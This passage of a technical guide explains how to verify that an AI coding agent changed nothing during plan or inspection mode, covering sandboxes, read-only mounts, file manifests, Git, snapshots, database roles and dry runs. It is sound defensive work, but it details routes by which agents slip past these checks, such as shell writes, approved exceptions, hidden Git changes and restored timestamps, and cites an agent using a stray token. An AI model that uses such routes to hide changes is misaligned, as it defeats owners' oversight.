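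GitHub corrected a similar mismatch in Copilot CLI, whose Assisted Permissions feature approves some actions without asking the user. Until a release of 25 November 2026, the feature could approve creating a Git branch or installing packages during plan mode, before the user had approved the plan. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes*, which collects GitHub's notes, lists the fix. Both actions are normal in a coding session but count as mutations during an inspection.

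A user can also tell Claude Code in conversation not to do something, such as pushing code to a server, and the classifier will block matching actions. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the restriction can be lost if the program shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that has to hold.

A checker also has to note when plan mode ended. Approving the plan ends plan mode, and the agent starts editing. Pressing Shift+Tab at the approval prompt approves the plan, although elsewhere it only switches modes. The final snapshot has to be taken before the approval, or it will include the first edits.

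### Read-only mounts

An operating system can block writes without examining the command. Every program must go through the kernel to change a file, and the kernel can deny the request whether it comes from `git status`, a test script or the agent program itself.

Ordinary file permissions are weak protection, because the agent usually runs as the user who owns the files, and a file's owner can restore write permission. A *read-only mount* is harder to undo. Mounting a directory makes it appear at some path, and if the mount is read-only, the kernel blocks all writes through that path. Making the mount writable again normally takes administrator rights, which the agent shouldn't have.

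The web shop's owner could run the agent in a container, an isolated environment that shares the machine's kernel but has its own view of the files. With the container software Docker, the command could look like this, where `agent-image` stands for an image with the agent installed:

```
docker run --rm -it \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  -v "$PWD/shop:/work:ro" \
  -v "$PWD/agent-home:/agent" -e HOME=/agent \
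  -w /work agent-image
```

The second line makes the container's own files read-only and adds a temporary directory in memory. The third mounts the shop's directory at `/work`, and `ro` makes the mount read-only. The fourth gives the agent a home directory outside the shop's directory for its plan, settings and session history. The last line starts the agent in `/work`.

If the agent now tries to edit `config.yaml`, the following happens:

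1. The agent program, or a command it started, asks the kernel to open `/work/config.yaml` for writing.
2. The kernel finds that the path belongs to a read-only mount.
3. It returns an error, usually shown as "Read-only file system", and the file stays as it was.

The protection applies to the path, not the files themselves. The shop's server runs outside the container and can still write to `orders.db`, either for a customer or because the agent sent it a request. The agent can send requests because the container in the example has network access, which the agent program needs to reach its model. If another disk is mounted inside the shop's directory, it may need its own read-only mark.

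A read-only mount can also affect the plan, because a test suite that can't create its temporary files may fail, and the agent may conclude that the shop's code is broken. Giving the tests a writable directory elsewhere often solves this. When it doesn't, an overlay can capture the writes in a separate layer and leave the original unchanged.

### The Codex read-only sandbox

Codex has a sandbox of its own that doesn't need a container. Its documentation separates two settings. The sandbox mode determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex asks the user to allow something beyond that. As of May 2026 a read-only inspection worked as follows:

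1. The user starts Codex with `--sandbox read-only --ask-for-approval never`. This is OpenAI's combination for automated runs that should only read files.
2. When the model requests a command, Codex starts it under a mechanism of the operating system. On macOS this is Seatbelt. On Linux it is Bubblewrap, which gives a process a restricted view of the files, together with seccomp, which limits the requests a process can make to the kernel.
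3. Any program that the command starts is subject to the same limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives `git`, package managers and test runners as examples.
4. If one of them tries to write to a protected path, the operating system refuses.
5. Codex doesn't ask for an exception, because the approval policy is `never`.

With the policy `on-request`, Codex can instead ask to make an edit or run a command, and the user can agree. The user may also have delegated approval to a reviewer agent, which can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions. Someone who approves ten requests in a row may not remember later that one was a write.

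Two other settings need checking. Codex supports rules that let commands that start with a given prefix run outside the sandbox, and a rule written for everyday work would also apply during the inspection. The default setup for a folder under version control, unlike read-only mode, lets Codex edit files in the working directory, so a session that ran "in the sandbox" could still have changed the shop's source code.

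When Codex runs in a container, the container's settings may prevent Codex's sandbox from working. OpenAI then advises running Codex without the sandbox and relying on the container for isolation. Without the sandbox, only a read-only mount in the container protects the target.

Claude Code also has a sandbox, but its defaults suit ordinary work better than inspection. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, it covers shell commands and the processes they start, and it allows them to write to the working directory. The built-in file-editing tools run outside the sandbox and follow the permission rules instead. University of Vermont guidance also notes that a control on either shell commands or the editing tools doesn't automatically cover the other.

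A command that fails in the sandbox may run again outside it if the user agrees. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it.

Documented settings can close these gaps. For the web shop, the owner could put this in the project's settings file before taking the first snapshot:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
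    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": { "denyWrite": ["."] }
  },
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Edit", "Write", "NotebookEdit", "mcp__*"]
  }
}
```

The first block requires a working sandbox, stops commands from being retried outside it and denies shell commands write access to the project directory. The second removes the editing tools and every MCP tool. Without an editing tool, the agent may be unable to save a plan file, but it can give the plan in its answer instead. The owner has to make sure that no other settings file exempts a command from the sandbox, and should also test whether the combination works as intended on the version in use.

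### The argument that no write was possible

A restraint supports the claim that the agent changed nothing only if four premises hold for the whole interval:

- **Every process covered.** Each process that worked for the agent, including subagents and background jobs, ran under the restraint.
- **Every path covered.** The restraint refused writes to every part of the target, by every path through which those processes could reach it.
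- **No helper outside.** No process outside the restraint changed the target at the agent's request.
- **No approved exception.** No user, rule or reviewing model let an action past the restraint.

Together, these conditions are enough to show that the agent didn't change the target. If it had, the change would have come from either one of its own processes or an outside process helping it. There were no outside helpers. The restraint covered all of the agent's own processes and blocked writes to every path in the target unless someone approved an exception, and nobody did.

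If a premise fails, it doesn't follow that the agent wrote anything. It means that this argument can't show that it didn't, and the checker needs other evidence. In most of the products and cases above, at least one premise fails:

| Case | Premise that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's plan mode as Ronacher found it | Every process covered | The prompt asked the model not to write, and the tools could still do so |
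| Cursor's plan mode after the change | Every path covered | Markdown files in the target are still writable |
| xAI's plan mode | Every process covered | The block on edits applies neither to the shell nor to subagents |
| Copilot CLI with the hard block | No helper outside | External tools can still act |
| Claude Code's plan mode with the classifier | No approved exception | The classifier can approve a command that writes |
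| Claude Code's sandbox with default settings | Every path covered | The working directory is writable |
| Codex in read-only mode with approvals on request | No approved exception, if anyone approved a write | An approved action can go beyond the sandbox |
| The web shop on a read-only mount, with its server running | No helper outside | The server saves a test order when the agent sends one |

The Codex setting that never asks for approval does best among these examples. Its sandbox covers the commands and the programs they start, and nobody can approve an exception during the run. The checker still has to confirm that no rule lets a command run outside the sandbox, that no connected tool can reach the target, and that the agent can't contact the shop's server. This argument covers only what is on this machine, so a payment account needs its own restraints.

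### The negative test

Configuration files show what someone intended. To find out whether the restraint works, the checker makes a harmless attempt to write and confirms that it fails. This is a *negative test*. In the container from the web shop example, it takes four commands:

```
outside:  touch shop/no-write-test && rm shop/no-write-test    must succeed
inside:   touch /tmp/no-write-test                             must succeed
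inside:   touch /work/no-write-test                            must fail
outside:  ls shop/no-write-test                                must find nothing
```

`touch` creates an empty file if none of that name exists, so if the restraint doesn't work, the only result is a stray file. The first command shows that the write would succeed without the restraint. If it fails, the cause may be a spelling mistake or a full disk, and a failed write inside the container wouldn't show that the restraint works. The second command shows that commands run normally inside the container, the third tests the restraint, and the last confirms the result from outside. The owner should run all four before taking the baseline snapshot, because creating and deleting a file changes the directory's modification time.

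A test of write protection has to attempt a write that reaches the mechanism meant to block it. Asking the agent to create a file may not do this, because a well-behaved model in plan mode may refuse, which shows only that it followed its instructions on that occasion. In Codex, the `codex sandbox` command runs any command under the sandbox without involving the model, and on macOS it can also log what the sandbox denied. The test has to use the same profile as the real run.

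Built-in editing tools are harder to test this way because normally only the model calls them. The checker can ask the agent to try an edit, and should then look in the session record for a request that the program rejected. If the record contains no request, the test hasn't happened.

One failed write tests only one way of writing to one location. The shop's owner might want to test a direct shell command, a script that starts another program, the editing tool and a subagent, each against the source tree, the `.git` directory, a directory that Git ignores and the owner's real home directory. That makes 16 attempts, most of which can run from a short script. To test the premise about helpers, the owner can try to open a connection to the shop's server from inside the sandbox, without sending an order. That attempt should fail as well.

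A negative test can't rule out an exception someone approves later or a route nobody thought to try. Its result also applies only to the version and settings tested. Releasebot lists six Copilot CLI releases for 25 November 2026 alone, including preliminary ones. The checker should therefore switch off automatic updates, record the version, and repeat the test with the same settings after the final snapshot. If a write succeeds then, the restraint may have been missing during the run too, so the session no longer counts as one in which the agent could not write.

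## Comparing files before and after

If a write gets past the restraints, or if the agent has to run with ordinary permissions, the checker can still compare the target's files before and after the run. System administrators have long used such comparisons to find out what an intruder changed. Many kept a list of file names, sizes and modification times and later compared it with the files on the machine. An intruder with administrator rights could evade this check by altering a file and restoring its old modification time.

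Tripwire, a program released in November 1992, made it harder to hide changes from a before-and-after comparison. Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, describe how it stores a hash of each file's contents alongside its permissions, owner, size and times. On later runs it lists the files added, deleted or altered since. Older tools also checked files by a computed value, but the ones Kim and Spafford reviewed used weak checksums, were hard to update or couldn't easily detect added files.

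### Making and comparing two manifests

A *manifest* is a list of every path inside the boundary, with the details needed to tell whether it has changed. For the web shop's directory, the check goes as follows:

1. Stop everything else that writes there, such as the server, scheduled jobs and editors that save automatically. If the agent needs the server, stop it only while making each manifest.
2. From an administrator account that the agent can't use, list every path, including hidden files, files Git ignores and empty directories.
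3. Record each path's type, size, permissions and owner, the target of each symbolic link (an entry that points to another path), and a hash of each regular file's contents.
4. Store the list where the agent can't write.
5. Run the agent, and wait until every process it started has ended.
6. Stop the other writers again and make a second list with the same commands.
7. Compare the two lists.

On Linux, three commands cover steps 2 to 4, where `/check` is a directory that only the administrator can write to:

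```
cd shop
find . -printf '%p  %y  %m  %U:%G  %s  %l\n' | sort > /check/before.meta
find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort -k 2 > /check/before.hash
```

The first `find` prints the path, type, permissions, owner and group, size and link target. The second computes a SHA-256 hash of every regular file. After the run, the same commands write `after.meta` and `after.hash`, and `diff` compares each with its counterpart from before the run.

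One of the unexplained differences in the shop's earlier run was a change of permissions on `config.yaml`. In the manifests it would look like this:

```
before.meta:  ./config.yaml  f  600  1000:1000  412
after.meta:   ./config.yaml  f  644  1000:1000  412
```

The code 600 lets only the owner read and write the file, while 644 lets every user of the machine read it. A checker who kept only hashes would have missed this change. These commands don't record the access lists and extended attributes (extra labels) that some systems attach to files, so checking those requires another tool.

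The command `sha256sum --check` rereads only the files named in an old list, so it doesn't detect a file the agent added. To detect added files, the checker has to make a new list and compare it with the old one. If the hashing program can't read a file, it prints an error and carries on, and the file is then missing from both lists. Each such error means that a file wasn't compared, even if `diff` prints nothing.

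### Protecting the baseline

An agent can hide any change if it can edit the first manifest or replace the program that makes the second manifest. Kim and Spafford recommended keeping Tripwire's database on read-only media. They also made the program self-contained, because an intruder could have replaced a standard tool such as `diff`. A coding agent can cause the same problem by adding a line to a shell start-up file that makes `sha256sum` run a different program, so the check should run from a separate account.

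The list of expected differences needs the same protection as the baseline. Tripwire lets the administrator choose which attributes of each file may change. For a log file, for example, it can ignore the size, times and hashes but still report a new owner. It saves these choices in the database with the baseline and uses the saved copy for the comparison, so a later edit to the configuration file can't stop Tripwire from reporting a change to a file already in the database.

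*Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) collects reports from users. In at least seven cases, Tripwire had alerted administrators to an intruder. Dozens of other sites used it to keep track of their own staff, and some administrators found hundreds of altered programs, then learned that a colleague had changed them without telling anyone. One site discovered a failing disk.

These reports show that the comparison finds real changes, including ones nobody was looking for, but the checker may have to look elsewhere to find out who made them. They don't show how often Tripwire missed something, because administrators couldn't report intrusions they never learned of. At one site, the administrators made the baseline from a machine they believed was clean, but it was the first one the intruder had attacked. Similarly, if an earlier agent session left a script in the shop's directory,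 both manifests will include it and the comparison won't report it.

### Hash trees

A manifest of a large project can have hundreds of thousands of lines. A *hash tree* condenses it to a single hash for the whole directory and makes the two states quicker to compare. The hash of a file is computed from its contents, while the hash of a directory covers the list of what it contains:

$$h(\text{file}) = \text{SHA-256}(\text{contents})$$

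$$h(\text{directory}) = \text{SHA-256}(\text{type, mode, hash and name of each child, in a fixed order})$$

The *mode* is the permission code, such as 644. For a symbolic link, the checker hashes the target path. No parent directory lists the top directory, so the checker has to record its permissions separately.

Suppose the shop's directory has 245 files, and the agent changes one byte of `refund.py`, which raises a fee from 2 to 3. The two-character codes below are made-up stand-ins for real hashes, which have 64 characters.

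```
                             before   after
shop/                          a1      7c    changed
  app.py                       20      20
  config.yaml                  5e      5e
  images/     (200 files)      93      93
  payments/                    b4      0d    changed
    card.py                    61      61
    refund.py                  c8      f2    changed
    tax.py                     3b      3b
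  templates/  (40 files)       d7      d7
```

The new byte changes the hash of `refund.py` from `c8` to `f2`. The hash of `payments/` covers this text, in which the second line is now different:

```
before:  file 644 61 card.py       after:  file 644 61 card.py
         file 644 c8 refund.py             file 644 f2 refund.py
         file 644 3b tax.py                file 644 3b tax.py
```

Changing one file in `payments/` changes that directory's hash from `b4` to `0d`. The text for `shop/` includes this hash, so the top hash changes too. The tree has 249 hashes, one for each of the 245 files and four directories, and only the hashes of the file, `payments/` and `shop/` change.

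To find the altered file, the checker first compares the two top hashes. They differ, so it compares the five entries below and finds that only `payments/` has changed. It then compares the three files in that directory and finds that `refund.py` was altered. This takes $1 + 5 + 3 = 9$ comparisons, against 245 for a plain list of files. The 200 images need only one comparison, because equal directory hashes mean that everything below them is equal. In a tree with three levels and ten entries in each directory, finding one altered file among 1,000 takes $1 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 31$ comparisons.

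A hash tree saves work only in the comparison, because the checker still has to read every file to compute the second tree. The top hash is short enough to send to a colleague before the run, and the colleague can then confirm that nobody has replaced the baseline. The checker should also store the rest of the first tree, which is needed to find the altered file if the top hash changes.

Git stores each version of a project as a hash tree. If a commit changes 2 files in a project of 1,000, Git stores new contents for those 2 and refers to the existing hashes for the other 998. Each entry in a Git directory listing has a name, a type and a hash. The type records whether a file is executable but not its other permissions, so changing `config.yaml` from 600 to 644 wouldn't change any hash in the tree.

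### What a matching hash rules out

If a file's contents change, the chance that its SHA-256 hash stays the same is about $2^{-256}$, or 1 in $10^{77}$. If an agent altered a million files, the chance that any of them kept its old hash would be about $2^{-236}$. These figures treat the hash of the new contents as a random number. Nobody has published a practical way to deliberately construct a different file with a given SHA-256 hash.

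Shorter checksums are much weaker. Kim and Spafford computed several kinds for 254,686 files at Purdue University and Sun Microsystems. A 16-bit checksum produced more than 24,000 collisions, a 32-bit one produced five, and the three 128-bit functions produced none. On a workstation of the time, forging a match for a system program took 0.42 seconds with a 16-bit checksum and four hours with a 32-bit one. Finding no accidental collisions doesn't prove that a function resists deliberate ones. Researchers have since learned how to construct different files with the same hash under MD5, one of the 128-bit functions tested.

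The main risk is that the agent changes a file the manifest doesn't cover. If the manifest covers 9,950 of 10,000 files and the agent changes one at random, the chance of missing the change is 0.5%. That is more than $10^{74}$ times the chance that the changed file has the same SHA-256 hash as the original. The risk is often higher in practice, because people tend to leave out caches, installed libraries and temporary directories. They do so because programs keep writing to them, but an agent's commands often write there too.

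A narrow comparison can still be the right choice if the claim is equally narrow. The program Pitboss has a coding agent carry out a written plan in phases, and the agent is supposed to change the code but not the plan. Before each phase, Pitboss computes a SHA-256 hash of `plan.md` and saves a copy. If the file has changed when the agent finishes, Pitboss restores the copy and stops. In Pitboss's source code, the comparison covers every byte, so even an added space counts as a change. A missing file produces an error. The comparison doesn't cover permissions or edits that the agent has already undone.

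The comparison also can't detect edits made after it runs. Pitboss itself updates `plan.md` after the comparison, at the end of a phase, to mark the next one as current, so the comparison doesn't have to allow for that change. But Pitboss can also run two agents after the comparison, one to fix failing tests and another to review the result. The documented sequence has no second comparison, so if either agent edited the plan, the edit would become part of the baseline for the next phase.

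### Git's working-tree comparison

Many developers rely on `git status` to see what an agent changed. It's quick and needs no preparation, but it only shows what a developer could include in the next commit. Unlike a manifest, it can miss changes made since the agent started. For example, Pitboss keeps `plan.md` in a directory that Git ignores, so `git status` wouldn't show an edit to it.

| What the agent did | Plain `git status` | How to find the change |
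|---|---|---|
| Edited `app.py`, which Git tracks | Shows it | |
| Added a file that no ignore pattern matches | Shows its name or its new directory | |
| Edited `.env`, which Git ignores | Doesn't show it | Hash the file |
| Edited `app.py` and committed the edit | Doesn't show the file | Compare with the commit from before the run |
| Added a hook | Doesn't show it if it's in `.git/hooks` | Hash the hooks directory |
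| Made `config.yaml` readable by everyone | Doesn't show it | Record permissions |
| Created an empty directory | Doesn't show it | List directories |

An edit that the agent commits is the easiest to overlook because `git status` doesn't report it. According to Git's manual, the command compares the files with the index and the index with the current commit, which now includes the edit. The owner should record the commit's identifier before the run and compare the files against that commit with `git diff` afterwards. `git status --ignored` lists ignored files by name but doesn't show whether their contents have changed.

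Git hooks matter because one could run when the developer next commits. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that hooks don't appear in `git diff` and recommends listing `.git/hooks` after every agent session. A listing shows a new hook but may not reveal an edit to an existing one, so hashing the hook files is safer. Git's manual notes that the `core.hooksPath` setting can move hooks to another directory, so the checker has to look at that setting too.

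Git omits most file metadata by design. According to the archived Git SCM Wiki, Git can't track ownership, modification and access times, access lists, hard links (extra names for the same file), empty directories, or any permissions except the executable bit. In *git support for "xattrs" (extended filesystem attributes)?* (Hamano, 2024), Git's maintainer likewise wrote that Git tracks contents, path names and the executable bit.

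An agent can also change what Git reports. Git reads ignore patterns from a file inside `.git` and one in the user's home directory, as well as from the project's tracked `.gitignore`, so a new pattern in either place can hide a new file without altering any tracked file. The `--assume-unchanged` setting makes Git skip edits to a tracked file. Another setting can specify a program that reports changed files to Git, and `git status` then runs that program. To guard against these changes, the checker can hash the `.git` directory and Git's settings in the home directory before running any Git command. Some differences in `.git` are harmless, such as an index refreshed by `git status`.

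### Why modification times are a shortcut

Git is fast because it normally rereads a file only if its size, modification time or another detail differs from what is recorded in Git's index. Git's documentation gives timings for the Linux source code, which then had over 20,000 files. On a desktop processor from the mid-2000s, a comparison took 2.22 seconds when Git had to check every file's contents and 0.14 seconds when the recorded details were enough.

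The shortcut can fail if two writes come close together. Suppose Git records `app.py`, and a program replaces one character in it within the same tick of the filesystem's clock. The size and modification time stay the same, so the file looks unchanged. To prevent this, Git also compares the contents of any file whose modification time is equal to or later than the index's. *The git index race condition* proves that, in general, if the details match and Git examined the file strictly later than its modification time, the contents match too.

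Comparing only sizes and modification times can miss a change, because a program running as a file's owner can set the modification time back with the `touch` command. Unix-like systems also keep a *change time*, which the kernel updates whenever someone writes to the file or changes its permissions. Programs can't set the change time directly, so it's the better timestamp to record, and Git compares it too. But someone with administrator rights can still get around it by changing the system clock. A new timestamp is therefore a reason to look at a file, but files with old timestamps still need to be hashed.

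### Filesystem snapshots

ZFS and Btrfs are filesystems, the software that organises files on a disk, and both can take snapshots themselves. They use *copy-on-write*, which means that when a program changes part of a file, the filesystem writes the new data to free space and leaves the old data in place. To take a snapshot, it only has to keep the old data. This is almost instant however large the directory is, and it uses extra disk space only as files change.

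If the shop's directory is a ZFS dataset, the unit that ZFS can snapshot, the owner could run:

```
zfs snapshot tank/shop@before
    (run the agent)
zfs snapshot tank/shop@after
zfs diff tank/shop@before tank/shop@after
```

The `zfs diff` command lists the paths that were added, removed, renamed or modified between two snapshots. ZFS records when it wrote each block, so it can skip everything older than the first snapshot. Btrfs can produce a similar list with `btrfs send`, which works out the differences between two read-only snapshots. Both systems also keep the old contents, so the owner can see what changed within a file.

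The list can include files with the same contents in both snapshots because someone wrote to them in between. This helps here because it can reveal a temporary change, such as the debug edit to `config.yaml`.

A snapshot covers only one dataset, or one *subvolume* on Btrfs. If another is mounted inside the shop's directory, it needs a separate snapshot. A snapshot may also lack data that a running program hasn't yet written to disk, so it's still worth stopping the server first. An agent with administrator rights could delete the snapshots, but an ordinary account normally can't.

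| Method | What it covers | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes and modification times | Every listed path | One quick lookup per path | A program can restore an old time |
| Full hashing | Contents of every listed file, and any metadata recorded with them | Reads every file in full, before and after | Paths left off the list |
| Git | Contents and executable bit of tracked files, and names of new ones | Reads few files | Ignored files, hooks, committed edits, most metadata |
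| ZFS or Btrfs snapshots | Everything in the dataset or subvolume at one moment | Almost instant to take; comparing takes longer the more has changed | Anything stored elsewhere |

Hashing every file in full is practical for most source code. At 500 megabytes a second, a 5-gigabyte project takes ten seconds for each manifest, while 2 terabytes takes over an hour. Kim and Spafford heard from two large sites that ran Tripwire every hour with all its hash functions enabled, and each run was still going when the next one started. The web shop's owner could hash the whole directory and use `git diff` to read any changes to the source code. A filesystem snapshot is worth adding if the disk already supports it, mainly because the files in it won't change while the owner hashes them.

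### Errors from checking a live tree

If the owner can't stop the other writers, a manifest may describe a state that never existed. Suppose a program replaces the first and last records of a large file after the checker has hashed the first record but before it reaches the last. The resulting hash will match neither the old file nor the new one. If this happens in the first manifest, the comparison will report a change even if the agent did nothing.

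Hashing a live tree can also miss changes. If the agent left a background job running, the job may write to `app.py` just after the checker has hashed it for the second manifest. The manifest can also omit a file if someone moves it from a directory the checker hasn't listed yet to one it has already listed.

A checker can detect many of these errors by recording each file's size and change time before and after hashing it, and hashing it again if either has changed. The checker can also make two manifests in a row before the agent starts. If they differ, something else is writing to the directory, and the owner should find it or plan a control run. Administrators who used Tripwire told Kim and Spafford that files changed for many reasons they hadn't foreseen, so they valued being able to update the database.

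The check can also change the target. Reading a file may update its access time, so a manifest that includes access times can show differences on files that only the checker has read. Kim and Spafford warned that thousands of such lines could hide a dangerous change of ownership, and Tripwire's standard setting for read-only files ignores only the access time. Leaving out access times is usually right for an agent check too. If the owner wants to know which files the agent read, the checker can hash a filesystem snapshot instead of the live files. Even then, an old access time doesn't prove that nobody read the file, because Linux skips many access-time updates by default.

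Transient changes often alter timestamps. The debug edit leaves `config.yaml` with its old hash but a new change time. If the agent creates a temporary file and deletes it, the directory has a new modification time. The owner can record both by adding `%T@` and `%C@` to the first `find` command, preferably in a separate list so that harmless timestamp differences don't obscure other changes. The timestamps show that something happened and roughly when, but not what the file contained in the meantime or which program wrote to it. Finding that out requires a record of the writes themselves.

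## Databases and remote services

File hashes don't help much with the shop's new database server, because it rewrites its own files during routine maintenance and their hashes can change even when no order has changed. The owner can't read the payment company's files at all. For both, the checker has to rely on the service's own permissions to block writes, and on its queries or logs to show what changed.

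### Read-only access in PostgreSQL

If the shop uses PostgreSQL, an open-source database system, the owner can give the agent an account without write permission, make its transactions read-only, or connect it to a *replica*, a second server that continuously copies the main one.

PostgreSQL calls an account a *role*. These commands create one that can read the shop's tables:

```
CREATE ROLE inspector LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
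GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO inspector;
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO inspector;
ALTER ROLE inspector SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

The database checks the role's permissions on every statement, so the restriction applies however the agent connects. TigerData, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, recommends a dedicated role for this reason in *Best practices for AI agents*. Its agent tools also have a read-only mode, in which the server rejects writes. But the setting TigerData suggests for most agent work protects only services tagged as production, so it wouldn't protect an untagged live database.

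A role with only `SELECT` permission can still change data by calling functions. PostgreSQL runs a function marked `SECURITY DEFINER` with its owner's permissions, and by default every role may call a new function. If the shop has such a function for refunds, `SELECT refund_order(2)` changes a table that the role can't write to directly. The owner should list these functions and withdraw the role's access to them.

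The last command in the example makes the role's transactions read-only by default. A *transaction* is a group of statements that the database applies together or not at all. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a read-only transaction can't insert, update or delete rows, except in temporary tables, and can't create, alter or drop anything. It also blocks `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` for any of the commands it forbids. `EXPLAIN` only shows how the database would carry out a statement, while `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` carries it out and times it. Without this restriction, a planning agent could delete rows while trying to measure how long a clean-up would take.

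But any user, including the agent, can switch this default off in their own session. For that reason, *default_transaction_read_only*, a third-party reference page on postgresqlco.nf, describes the setting as protection against accidents rather than a security measure. A tool that opens a read-only transaction and then runs whatever text the agent supplies may have the same weakness. If the tool accepts several statements at once, the agent can end the transaction with `COMMIT`, and the next statement runs with the role's ordinary permissions.

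A read-only transaction can also use `NOTIFY` to send a notification to any connected program that is listening for it. If the shop has a program that emails a customer whenever it receives a notification, the agent can trigger the email without writing a row.

A replica is stricter. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby*, the documentation for querying a replica, explains that transactions there never get a transaction identifier and can't write to the *write-ahead log*, the record in which PostgreSQL stores each change before applying it to the tables. The replica therefore rejects writes even to temporary tables, as well as notifications, and no session can switch the restriction off. Some effects remain possible:

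- The replica still writes to its own disk, for example when it sorts a large result, although the data values don't change.
- A query can write to a different database through an extension called `dblink`. That database could be the main server, if the agent has a password for it.
- If the main server fails and the replica takes over, open sessions stay connected and can then start transactions that write.
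- With a setting called `hot_standby_feedback`, the main server keeps old row versions for as long as queries on the replica need them. A long query by the agent can then make the main server's tables take up more space.

| Method | What it blocks | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Role with only `SELECT` | Direct writes to permanent tables | Functions that write with their owner's permissions |
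| Read-only transaction | Writes to permanent tables, including those inside functions | Notifications, and starting a new transaction that can write |
| Replica | All writes to the replica's data, and notifications | Writes to other databases, and writes after it takes over |

The owner can combine all three. A replica gives the strongest protection, and a restricted role still limits the agent if the replica becomes the main server. Recording `SHOW in_hot_standby` before and after the run shows whether the server was still a replica at the end.

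PostgreSQL's documentation has been wrong about these limits before. Ishii, in *Document bug regarding read only transactions*, pointed out that the manual for version 10 said a read-only transaction could advance a *sequence*, the counter that supplies new order numbers. In fact the command fails with an error. That mistake was harmless, since the restriction was tighter than the manual claimed, but it's a reason to run a negative test here as well:

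```
UPDATE orders SET status = status WHERE false;
```

PostgreSQL checks whether the role is allowed to run the update before it looks for matching rows, so the restriction should produce an error. Without the restriction, the command succeeds but matches no rows. This is harmless unless the table has a trigger (an automatic action) that runs once per statement, even if no rows match. The owner should test the role with the read-only default switched off, because a read-only transaction would produce an error even if the role were unrestricted.

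### Read-only roles in the cloud

The large cloud providers each have a broad read-only role: `ReadOnlyAccess` at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Viewer at Google Cloud and Reader at Microsoft Azure. These roles block the provider's commands for creating, changing and deleting resources, which covers most of what is needed to verify that the agent changed nothing. The provider enforces them on its own servers, so the agent can't get around them by using a different program.

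Read-only roles don't stop the agent from finding a more powerful credential. AWS's `ReadOnlyAccess` policy lets its holder download stored files and read the settings of cloud functions, where developers sometimes leave passwords. An agent that finds a key there can use it to act under another identity, as the PocketOS agent did with a stray token. AWS also has a narrower policy, `ViewOnlyAccess`, which lets its holder list resources but not read most of their contents. Azure's Reader role doesn't let its holder list a storage account's access keys, because those keys would allow writing.

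Some permissions classed as read access also allow changes. For example, AWS classes receiving a message from an SQS queue as a read, but doing so hides the message from other programs for a time, 30 seconds by default, and adds one to its receive count. Many queues move a message to a separate "dead-letter" queue when that count passes a limit. If the shop keeps its confirmation emails in such a queue, an agent that looks at the messages several times could stop a customer from getting one.

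The owner should therefore start from the narrowest role that allows the inspection, then remove any individual permissions that have effects of this kind.

### Why a read request may still act

Most remote services use HTTP, the protocol of the web. Each request has a *method*, such as `GET` to fetch something or `DELETE` to remove it. The current standard, RFC 9110 (2022), calls a method *safe* if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. `GET`, `HEAD`, `OPTIONS` and `TRACE` are safe in this sense.

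HTTP's definition of a safe method covers only what the client requests. Under the standard, a server may still log each `GET` or charge an advertiser when someone follows an advertisement, and the client isn't held accountable for these effects. A no-change check is stricter because it covers any change the agent caused, whether or not the agent requested it.

A well-known failure came in May 2005, when Google released Web Accelerator, a browser add-on that fetched a page's links in advance so that the next page would load faster. Fetching a link sends a `GET` request, which should have been harmless. But some web applications used ordinary links for actions such as deleting a page, and the add-on followed those links too, with the logged-in user's permissions. The software company 37signals reported that users of Backpack, its online organiser, were losing pages. The "Are you sure?" box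 didn't help, because it appeared only when a person clicked the link.

The applications were at fault under the standard, but the users still lost their pages. An agent that explores an administration site by opening every link could cause the same loss. A filter that allows only `GET` requests therefore protects the target only if the service handles those requests without changing data.

The same filter can also block requests that only read data. Many services use GraphQL, a query language in which reads and writes usually go to the same address as `POST` requests. To tell them apart, the filter has to examine the request body, where GraphQL labels write operations as *mutations*.

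Even a well-designed service may create something in response to a read. Vault, which manages passwords and keys, can generate temporary AWS credentials when a program reads an address in Vault with `GET`. In one common setup, each read creates a new user in the AWS account, so an agent that reads the address just to see what is there changes the account.

### What dry runs can trigger

A *dry run* shows what a command would change without making the change. Dry runs on the real system are useful to planning agents because they often reveal problems that reading the configuration wouldn't.

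Terraform is a tool that creates cloud resources from configuration files. Its `terraform plan` command reads the current state of the resources, compares it with the configuration and prints the changes needed. It doesn't make those changes, but other things can happen along the way:

1. Terraform normally takes a lock on its record of the resources, if the place that stores the record supports locks. A colleague can't deploy until the plan finishes, and a crashed plan may leave the lock behind.
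2. It reads the *data sources* in the configuration, which supply information from elsewhere. One type, called `external`, runs a program on the user's machine. Terraform's documentation expects the program to have no side effects, but Terraform doesn't enforce this.
3. If one of the data sources asks Vault for temporary credentials, planning creates them.

The owner can search the configuration for data sources before letting an agent run the command, and give Terraform read-only cloud credentials. These credentials limit what Terraform can do in the cloud account, but an external program could use other credentials it finds on the machine.

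Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, has a server-side dry run. When a user runs `kubectl apply --dry-run=server`, the server checks the user's permissions, fills in default values and validates the result, then returns the object without storing it. It may also call *admission webhooks*, separate programs that can reject or modify a change. Each webhook's author declares whether it has side effects, and Kubernetes rejects a dry run that would call a webhook declared to have side effects it can't suppress. The declaration may be wrong, like the read-only hint on an MCP tool, in which case the webhook could create a record during the dry run.

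A server-side dry run needs the same permission as the real change, so an agent that can do one can make the change by leaving out the dry-run flag. `kubectl diff` needs this permission too, because it uses a dry run to work out the new state. It is safer to give the agent read access only, and have a separate program with write permission accept the agent's proposed configuration and always add the flag.

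### Comparing rows before and after

If the agent had access that could have changed something, the checker can compare the service's records. In the *Agent-Diff* benchmark, Pysklo and colleagues model a service as a set of database tables. They copy every table before and after a run, and define three sets of changes for each:

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = T_{\text{after}} \setminus T_{\text{before}}$$

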